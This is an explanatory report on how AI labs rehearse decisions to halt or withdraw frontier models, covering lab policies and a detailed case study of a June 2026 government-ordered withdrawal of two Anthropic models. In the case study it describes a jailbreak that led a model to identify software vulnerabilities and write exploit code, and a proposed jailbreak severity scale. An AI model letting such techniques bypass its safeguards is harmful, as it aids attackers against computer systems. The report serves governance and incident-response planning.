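# Rehearsing the decision to halt a frontier AI model

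## What a halt is, what a drill is, and what AI labs have promised

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most people use the models through a chat product or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The lab can stop the model as long as it controls that access. It may want to do so because tests during training revealed a dangerous ability, because somebody found a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards), or because an intruder gained access to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

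A halt is any decision to stop or cut back a model, and a drill is a planned rehearsal of that decision. Labs have reason to rehearse because in a real halt they are likely to have only hours to decide, while experts disagree about the evidence. A wrong decision may harm people by leaving a dangerous model running, or abruptly take a harmless model away from customers who built their work on it. Nuclear plants, power companies and central banks practise comparable decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic each promised in writing to run their own drills, but neither company's main safety policy still contains that promise.

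### The kinds of halt

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, listed the ways in which a lab can halt a model after release. They wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and took much of their approach from the way security teams respond to computer break-ins. Their list has five categories:

- User restrictions. The lab blocks particular people or groups. It can also do the reverse and keep an allowlist, a list of trusted customers who retain access when everyone else loses it.
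- Access limits. The lab caps the number of prompts a user may send per hour, the number of calls the model may make to other software, or the number of users or applications it serves.
- Feature restrictions. The lab shortens the stretch of text the model can handle at once, stops customers from fine-tuning the model (training it further for their own purposes), filters out dangerous outputs such as malware, or limits how far the model can act on its own.
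- Use restrictions. The lab forbids high-stakes applications, offers narrower versions of the model, or cuts it off from tools such as a web browser.
- Shutdown. The lab takes the model off the market, cuts power to the machines that run it, destroys it, or bars its return until an independent review approves.

Withdrawal is a type of shutdown in which a lab removes a deployed model from all its users. An older or weaker fallback model may then handle their requests. A lab can also try a rollback, which replaces the model with an earlier version. O'Brien and colleagues noted that the lab may have to withdraw the earlier version too if nobody knows whether it has the same fault.

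Labs can combine these measures, and two invented cases in the same paper show how the response can depend on whether safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, can safely keep their access. In the first, a company raises its hourly prompt limit, and users build autonomous agents that somebody then turns against the government of a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had already listed as safety-critical. In the second, attackers use a leaked rival model to write prompts that get past a company's filters, and the company's model starts giving out dangerous biological information. The company considers keeping access open for its listed customers, but removes the model for everybody because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts and continue.

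All of this assumes that the lab still controls access. Once a lab has released a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't enforce most of these restrictions, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged. They also worried that shutdown gets harder the longer a model has been in use. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, so few customers depended on either. But removing a model built into thousands of other products can break those products, and in some industries it could lead to deaths.

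Before release, a lab can also halt by pausing training or by withholding the launch of a finished model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides for both. A model that reaches the company's "High" level of dangerous capability may not launch until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a similar rule for pausing training when security lagged behind capability. For models already in use, if Anthropic could neither put the required safeguards in place nor find a stopgap, it would "de-deploy" the model and substitute a less capable one. It expected to need this step rarely.

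That coverage of deployed models was less common than it might seem. METR, the research organisation that first proposed such policies, compared those published by twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. But METR's deployment category covers plans for what a company will do if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready. A company can satisfy it without having a written rule for halting a model that millions of people are already using. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, finds this gap in OpenAI's framework, which it reads as addressing stopping only while a model is in development. The closest OpenAI comes to a rule for deployed models is a sentence committing it to check the evidence and review its safeguards if they seem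 not to be working.

A halt to development, at least, is no longer a remote prospect. *The Law of Stop* quotes an OpenAI statement of 7 August 2026, in which the company said it could not rule out, based on preliminary tests, that a model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A lab deciding whether to halt would have to rely on this kind of unclear evidence.

### The kinds of drill

Emergency planners describe a progression of drills, from conversation to live operation. The case of the company with the broken filters shows what each kind can do.

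The simplest drill is the tabletop exercise, in which decision-makers talk through a scenario without touching any system. An organiser gives them "injects", which are pieces of news or evidence such as a screenshot of a dangerous answer or a call from a hospital that relies on the model. A tabletop can show whether the people in the room agree on who decides, what evidence they would want, and whether their plan covers the listed customers. It doesn't test whether the plan would work, so if an engineer says that removing the model takes ten minutes, the others have to trust that estimate.

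In a functional exercise, teams carry out their real tasks against a simulated event. On-call staff sort through false alerts, lawyers and press officers draft real notices, and engineers run the removal procedure on a test copy of the system. This shows how long the tasks actually take and exposes ordinary failures that are easy to miss in a discussion, such as an expired password or a manager nobody can reach. The exercise doesn't involve customers' software, so it can't reveal what would break outside the company.

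In a full-scale exercise, the lab removes or restricts a model in the live service, perhaps for a small share of traffic or for a few minutes, and then restores it. Only this kind of exercise tests whether the fallback model can carry the load and whether the original comes back properly. But it puts real users at risk, and it is a weak test of judgement because everyone involved knows that the halt is planned and will be short.

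Unlike all of these, a wargame has an opposing side that makes its own choices. The hacked accounts don't have to be in the script, because a team playing the attackers may think of them, or of something worse. Wargames are good at exposing assumptions about what an adversary, a rival or a journalist will do. However, one game follows only one path, and the outcome depends heavily on who is playing.

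How realistic a drill needs to be depends on the halt. Withholding a launch is almost entirely a decision, so a good tabletop exercise can test most of it. Withdrawing a model from millions of users also depends on technical systems and other companies, which can't be tested through discussion.

Recent work on AI incidents recommends rehearsing the response to them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues that existing approaches to incident response do not fit the particular risks of frontier AI. It calls for tabletop and operational exercises on events such as model theft or a compromised training process. It also calls for standard playbooks on when to freeze fine-tuning, revoke API access or roll back a model, to be validated in exercises before companies adopt them widely. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends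 regular tabletop simulations so that staff do not forget emergency procedures or the lessons of past close calls. Both proposals are sensible, but neither is evidence that drills help a lab halt a model faster or more wisely.

### OpenAI's safety drills

OpenAI promised drills in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, which lists them with outside audits as accountability measures. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that advises OpenAI's leadership, would call for them at "a recommended minimum yearly basis". The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" by working out default responses to foreseeable emergencies, and to test those responses against the pressures of OpenAI's own business and culture.

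The test against business pressure stands out, because a safety team can write a sound plan and then find, in the week of a big launch, that nobody senior will carry it out. A rehearsal with the real executives is one of the few ways to learn that beforehand. OpenAI also described pausing deployment or development as a last resort, though a potentially necessary one. That strengthens the case for drills, because people don't get to practice a last resort in their everyday work.

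The promise had weaknesses. OpenAI could skip a year because the clause said "recommended", and the clause did not name any scenarios or require OpenAI to tell outsiders how a drill had gone. The framework included two worked examples of its decision process, one about a persuasive model and one about a forecast of critical hacking ability. In both, the advisory group accepts the evidence, the leadership agrees and the board lets the decision stand. Nobody objects that the tests are flawed or that a competitor is about to launch, though a drill could have included those objections.

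OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, and the main text of the new version has no commitment to drills. OpenAI disclosed the change in an appendix. In the tenth item of the change log, it says it will "deprioritize safety drills" in favour of continuous red-teaming and assessment of its safeguards, which it calls "a more durable approach". Red-teaming means having people attack a model's defences to find the weak points. It is unclear from the entry whether any drills were to continue.

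The reason for replacing the drill with red-teaming has some merit. Red-teaming can go on all year, whereas an annual drill covers one imagined emergency, and a weakness that a red team finds early may never become an emergency. The 2025 framework also suggests some measurements that overlap with a drill, such as how long it takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak and how quickly human monitoring teams respond. But red-teaming tests whether a safeguard will fail, and neither it nor the suggested measurements show what the company's leaders would do in the hours after a failure. The framework keeps a fast-track procedure for urgent risks but includes no commitment to practise it. Red-teaming also seems to reveal nothing about the effect of commercial pressure, which is what made the 2023 promise interesting.

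OpenAI said it had formal incident response plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025). The company described protocols specific to AI safety, thresholds for escalating a problem, named response leads, and on-call rotas across several departments. It also said it had worked lessons learned into the plans, but did not say whether those lessons came from real incidents or from exercises.

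OpenAI gave more detail in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to show how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework summarises OpenAI's internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The company may learn of a possible incident through automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether it counts as an AI safety incident, grade its severity and notify the right teams. Response teams look for the cause and the extent of the damage, and act to contain it if necessary. Afterwards, the company makes longer-term repairs and checks whether the law requires a report to the authorities.

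This is a standard sequence of steps, but the summary gives little detail on the matters a halt would raise. It covers containing an incident but not withdrawal or rollback, and it does not mention drills. OpenAI "may" conduct a retrospective afterwards "if needed". The new document does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as still the foundation of its approach when it published the document. The company's April 2025 decision to give drills a lower priority is therefore its latest public position on them.

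### Anthropic's readiness exercises

Anthropic's promise was more specific about what to rehearse but vaguer about when, since it set no frequency. Under the heading "Readiness", the May 2025 version of its policy committed the company to develop procedures for three situations: a pause in training after a model reaches a capability threshold, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak or other vulnerability in a deployed model. The procedures for the last situation would include restricting access in emergencies that the company could not handle any other way. Anthropic also promised to run exercises "to ensure our readiness". The clause was probably not new, because Anthropic's public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) describes the May 2025 version as a minor revision to a footnote about insider threats.

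*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, gave Anthropic 50% for its incident procedures. It gave credit for having a clause on them but objected that "we will develop" describes a future intention and that the policy did not specify what staff would do about a theft or a jailbreak. It also found no mention of sharing information with outsiders during an incident. These criticisms are fair, but two of Anthropic's three situations could end in a halt as defined here, so its promise to rehearse one was clearer than OpenAI's had been.

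In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, lists eight governance measures, from a designated safety officer to protection for employees who report violations, but readiness is not among them. Its two appendices deal with competitors and with the company's system of safety levels. The change log describes the February version as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate post for the reasons, whereas OpenAI's log had a line about drills. Version 3.4 took effect weeks after the withdrawal of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Its five changes concern the threshold for automated AI research and the handling of risk reports.

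The clause is no longer in the policy, but that doesn't show that Anthropic has given up the commitment. Anthropic notes that it deals with some legal requirements, including those of California's SB 53, in separate compliance frameworks, and a promise to hold exercises may survive there. The company may also run exercises without promising to. However, outsiders now have less leverage. Under the current policy, a third party reviews about once a year whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. Because those commitments no longer include exercises, the reviewer has no particular reason to ask about them.

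The rewrite also changed what a lab would rehearse. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to stop training if a model in training reached a certain level before security was ready, whatever competitors were doing. Anthropic now argues that a lab which pauses alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals. It commits to delay if either it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model or every relevant competitor has strong safety measures in place. Elsewhere it says that it would "strongly consider" a pause, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The decision to halt now depends more on judgement and less on a rule, so practice should, if anything, be worth more than it was under the old policy.

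### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's public commitments mostly cover the period before a model's release. METR lists version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework as including conditions for halting both deployment plans and development. The current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026. According to *The Law of Stop*, the framework has the company decide before release whether the remaining risk is unacceptable and, if so, withhold deployment, but it has no provision for a model already running. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute looked for a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents and found no information.

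If that reading is right, the framework contains no rule or procedure for participants in a withdrawal drill to follow. Google may well have internal procedures for pulling a faulty product, as any large software company would. But an outsider could not use the published framework to judge whether a drill at Google DeepMind had gone well.

### Published accounts of drills

No lab appears to have published an account of rehearsing a halt. The closest public examples are two tabletop exercises run by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, with AI companies among the participants. *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (Axios, 2024) describes the first, a four-hour exercise held in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, with more than 50 experts, including representatives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. The second tested a draft playbook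 for cooperation during AI security incidents.

The stated objectives of CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* include exploring how companies and government might share information about a cyber incident that involves AI, and examining how companies respond. The exercises did not set out to answer whether a lab should switch off its own model against its commercial interest.

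Labs may hold drills despite the lack of published accounts, since outsiders would probably not hear about them even if they were frequent. A realistic scenario describes a company's weak points, which is a good reason to keep it private. Axios noted that CISA withheld the details of its own scenario as standard practice. Neither OpenAI's clause on drills nor Anthropic's on readiness included a promise to publish results.

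## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after launching them. The US Commerce Department had ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July. This is probably the best-documented withdrawal of a frontier model. It is also the first that the US government is known to have forced, as a Wall Street Journal reporter told Sy and Hudgins of PBS.

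The case is poor evidence of whether a lab would stop its own model after its own staff found a danger, because the government imposed the halt and Anthropic opposed it. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. But Anthropic thought the evidence was weak, and a lab that refuses to halt on weak evidence might still halt on evidence it believed. The case is more useful for planning the practical parts of a drill, such as who answers the phone and which users a lab can cut off at short notice. But many of those details come from unnamed officials and unnamed people close to the company, who had reasons to make their own side look good.

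### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable 5, the version for the general public, came with strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. The government knew the launch was coming. A source close to the company said officials did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic later said it had received explicit approval.

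Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

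The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The agency said it believed users could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

This account of the main events of Friday 12 June, in Eastern time, comes from Cai and Haslett's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours...* (2026), Axios' *Anthropic's Fable 5 scramble* (2026), and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

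- Morning. Bessent, the White House chief of staff, the national cyber director and other senior officials met to discuss the model.
- About noon. Officials asked to speak to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.
- 1 pm. The government called Anthropic and told it to roll back the release because of a "national security threat", without further details. This is a company source's account, and the same source said that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.
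- Afternoon. Amodei took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the jailbreak was narrow, and they urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily.
- 5:21 pm. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls on both models.
- About 10 pm. Users lost access.

Anthropic took the models offline about nine hours after the first demand and less than five hours after the letter. It has not said how it spent the hours after the letter. It may have spent them on legal advice, further calls or the engineering itself, so the case gives only an upper limit on how long the lab needs to switch a model off.

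### Why everyone lost access

The order required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to any foreign person. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that it did not require a general shutdown. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a Canadian in Toronto, a Canadian on a work visa in Chicago, and Anthropic's foreign staff.

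Anthropic said it shut out everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners living in the United States. Checking passports would have wrongly excluded permanent residents, whom the export rules do not count as foreign. Lutnick's letter also warned of criminal and civil penalties, so letting even a few foreign users through by mistake was dangerous. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, wrote that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models completely. That is technically true, but the company seems to have had no other safe option that evening.

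Restricting Mythos 5 to an allowlist of trusted customers, one of the measures that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, would not have been enough to comply with the order. Anthropic already knew which organisations were using the model, but the order applied to individuals, and an American bank or software company on the list would have foreign employees too. When the Commerce Department relaxed the rule two weeks later, it exempted the approved organisations' foreign employees as well, which Anthropic could not have done on its own.

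The order also hindered Anthropic's work. Many of its foreign-born employees needed the models for their jobs, and those who counted as foreign persons could not lawfully use them until the government made an exception. The company presumably had to start repairing Fable 5's safeguards without some of the people who knew them best. A drill can easily reproduce this by telling part of the response team midway through that they have lost access.

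Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note on the order, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would help if the same order were repeated, but the next order might divide users by employer, country or what they do with the model. A lab would learn more from a drill that tests which groups of users it can separate within a few hours.

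### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

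Both were an awkward fit. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had advised in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* develops the second objection. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, but someone who prompts Fable 5 sees only the answer, never the weights or source code.

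The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign labs do this. But the essay notes that under export rules, giving a foreigner a program's machine-readable code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

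No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. A lab's lawyers may therefore have only hours to advise on an order of doubtful legality that carries criminal penalties. Anthropic complied and published its objections the same evening.

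### Reaching the chief executive

The two sides disagree about how hard Amodei was to reach. Officials told Cai and Haslett that when they tried to contact him after the Friday morning meeting, they heard he was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "absolutely false". A person close to the company said officials first asked for Amodei around noon and that he was on the phone within 75 minutes. Anthropic had offered other senior leaders in the meantime.

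Apart from the retreat, these accounts are fairly compatible. Seventy-five minutes would normally be a reasonable time to reach a chief executive by phone, but it is nearly as long as the deadline Anthropic says it faced. It is unclear whether officials accepted the offer to speak to someone else. They might have had little reason to if they doubted that a deputy could commit the company. A drill could make the chief executive unreachable for the first hour and have an official ask whoever answers whether they can withdraw the model that day.

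Relations between Anthropic and the administration were strained before Friday. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that a few weeks earlier the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls because an earlier Mythos model had reached a foreign company that officials said was linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off the company, a global telecoms business, without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan cited a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's launch. The administration had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, although officials denied that this influenced the order.

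This history may have affected how officials heard Amodei's arguments. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the controls on the company's reaction to the concerns. In a drill, whoever plays the government should probably start with a grievance, because a neutral official who only wants to understand the test results would make the exercise too easy.

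### The evidence and the deadline

Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter contained no specifics and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Officials felt they had "proof" after the NSA's review. Both accounts could be accurate. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, so Anthropic could have known the technique without knowing what the NSA had concluded from it.

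Officials may also have had a concern they did not mention. Albergotti reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the order came partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the report is right, Amodei spent the afternoon answering only part of the government's case. A drill could include this problem by giving the official intelligence that they are not allowed to reveal.

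The accounts of the deadline are harder to reconcile. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down...* (Nolan, 2026) reports this statement, along with senior officials' claim that they turned to export controls as a last resort after hours of requests. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that the issue was not real and that it would do nothing. By the company's account, it received 90 minutes' notice, immediately asked what the threat was so that it could fix it, and never refused to resolve the issue.

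If the 90 minutes began with the 1 pm call, they ended at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before the letter arrived. This partly supports the officials' claim that they kept trying. But even the whole afternoon was probably too short for a proper repair. Anthropic eventually fixed the problem by training a new classifier, and the controls lasted 18 days. The company has not said how much of that time the training took, but it would also have had to test the classifier and persuade the government that it worked. In practice, the choice on 12 June was between withdrawing the model and keeping it online with the jailbreak unrepaired. Suspending Fable 5 for the weekend or blocking all its cybersecurity work were possible compromises, but it is unclear whether anyone proposed them.

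### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic distinguishes between narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviours. On 12 June it described Amazon's finding as narrow. The model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if regulators withdrew every model with a flaw like this, no frontier lab could launch anything.

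Anthropic published fuller test results on 30 June. Several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models listed as tested on the exploit code could also reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned any exploit code. The company concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers had been blocking as a precaution.

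Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. The company gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained. By Sunday more than 40 security specialists had signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order.

However, the tests do not fully resolve the NSA's concern. They show that other models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's examples, but the NSA reportedly believed that users could strip away the guardrails. If so, other prompts might have drawn out abilities that only Fable 5 had. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards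 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If accurate, this is significant support, because Kessler named CAISI when a congresswoman asked him who assesses such risks. But strong safeguards can still have a flaw, and the government does not seem to have published its own evaluation.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the severity as unresolved. It also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had within hours developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 that worked on single exchanges, and within days had extended it to longer autonomous tasks. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's documentation.

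Judging by the published evidence, Anthropic was probably right about the examples in Amazon's report. That did not help it on 12 June, when officials had a contrary opinion from an agency they trusted and the two sides had not agreed on how to measure a jailbreak's severity.

### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

After the models returned, Anthropic published an early draft of such a measure, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions:

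- Capability gain. How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools that they already have?
- Breadth. For how many different targets or types of attack does it work?
- Ease of weaponisation. How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- Discoverability. How easily could an attacker obtain the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. The assessor may raise that level, for instance if nobody can fix the problem soon, but may not lower it.

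The capability score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it then would have scored as severe because no other tool could, but one that finds it today scores zero because every security scanner detects it.

According to Anthropic's account of Amazon's finding, the capability gain was at or near zero, so the jailbreak would have ranked at or near the bottom of the scale. The NSA would presumably have scored it higher. The scale would not have resolved that disagreement, but it might have focused the calls on the testable question of whether other models could do the same thing. Anthropic had a rough answer within the day, since its statement on 12 June named GPT-5.5 as a model with the same level of ability.

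CNAS proposed a different set of four criteria: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working through long tasks, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. The more important difference is that CAISI and the NSA would do the scoring. They would reproduce the attack, test it on other companies' models and then choose a response, from a patch to cutting off public access. Anthropic's rule against lowering a score gives some protection against a lab playing down its own problem, but the lab could still start with a score that is too low.

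Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary safeguards immediately after confirming a jailbreak in the most severe class on its scale. When it announced the scale, it did not say which level would justify withdrawing a model, so a lab that used the scale in a drill would have to decide that for itself.

### An alarm from an investor

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business. Its warning was probably more persuasive because it stood to lose money if Fable 5 failed. Sacks described the source of the warning as a highly credible partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government.

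It is unclear whether Amazon meant to raise an alarm. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy brought up the jailbreak on a call about another subject and stressed to Bessent that he was worried about every lab's frontier models. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Amazon has declined to discuss the details.

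In either case, the report reached the Treasury secretary before Anthropic and the government had a shared assessment of it. A drill that starts with the lab's own monitoring team finding a problem gives participants time that Anthropic did not have. A harder scenario would start with a call from an official who has already heard about the problem from one of the lab's investors. Participants would then have to find out who in the company received the original report and what they did with it.

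Anthropic has since announced a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, which suggests its earlier coverage had gaps. It also opened a public programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* praises the programme for letting researchers publish their findings after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, but calls it too narrow because it leaves out other dangers such as biological weapons.

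### The terms of return

For the first week, it was unclear to anyone outside the talks what Anthropic had to do to get its models back. A US official said that patching the jailbreak could end the dispute, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). In other press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude at Anthropic might be enough. Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington over the weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June.

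Two days later, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to Lutnick with twelve questions. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked when the government had first raised its concerns with Anthropic, whether the company had had a chance to fix the problem, what criteria would apply to restoring access, and who would decide. Someone running a drill could ask participants the same questions.

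The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. In his letter, Lutnick left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

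On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving either model, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with access through the big cloud companies to follow.

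The technical part of the settlement was the new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging work more often than before. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to people defending computer systems, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

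The government therefore accepted a good patch for one jailbreak and a set of promises, which is far less than guardrails that nobody can bypass. Anthropic might have offered something similar in the first few days if it had known this would be enough. A lab can prepare by writing down what it would offer in return for a restart, and a drill can test that offer against an official whose demands keep changing. In October, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic had warned investors in its IPO prospectus that the government could take similar action again.

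## Deciding in advance who may stop a model and who may restart it

The government, rather than Anthropic, decided to halt Fable 5. In most emergencies somebody inside the lab will have to decide, and they will need a decision right, which is written authority to order, block or reverse a halt. The largest labs have published rules about who approves a new model, but their rules are much vaguer about who may withdraw a model already in use, who may bring it back, and what happens when those people disagree.

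Written authority can also fail when people need it. OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive in November 2023, but agreed within five days to take him back. NASA's managers could have pursued photographs of the damaged space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and did not. A lab therefore needs to allocate rights clearly and practice using them. The safest allocation probably lets one person stop a model for a short time but requires more than one to restart it.

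### Who decides at each lab

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy. They decide whether the company has assessed its risks adequately and approve the plans that follow. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees that elects most of the directors. The board and the trust must both approve the assessment in one case, when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the dangers that rival models already pose.

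That exception is sensible, because a lab in a race can nearly always point to a rival. It also applies only to decisions to go ahead, so the policy doesn't require the board's approval to stop. But the procedure is built around reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It doesn't provide for a model that may have to be withdrawn within hours, or for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. The officer's duties include approving development and deployment decisions, which suggests that a release needs both of them. It is unclear whether the officer could withdraw a live model if the chief executive objected.

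Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes every final decision. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leaders appoint for one-year terms, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The leaders may decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", so they can halt a model without waiting for its advice but can also ignore that advice. For urgent risks, the group's chair is to work with the leaders on an immediate response. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course.

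OpenAI said in May 2026 that its Irish subsidiary is the legal provider of its most capable models in the European Union, and that the subsidiary's board oversees the most serious risks there. A halt in Europe could therefore involve a second board.

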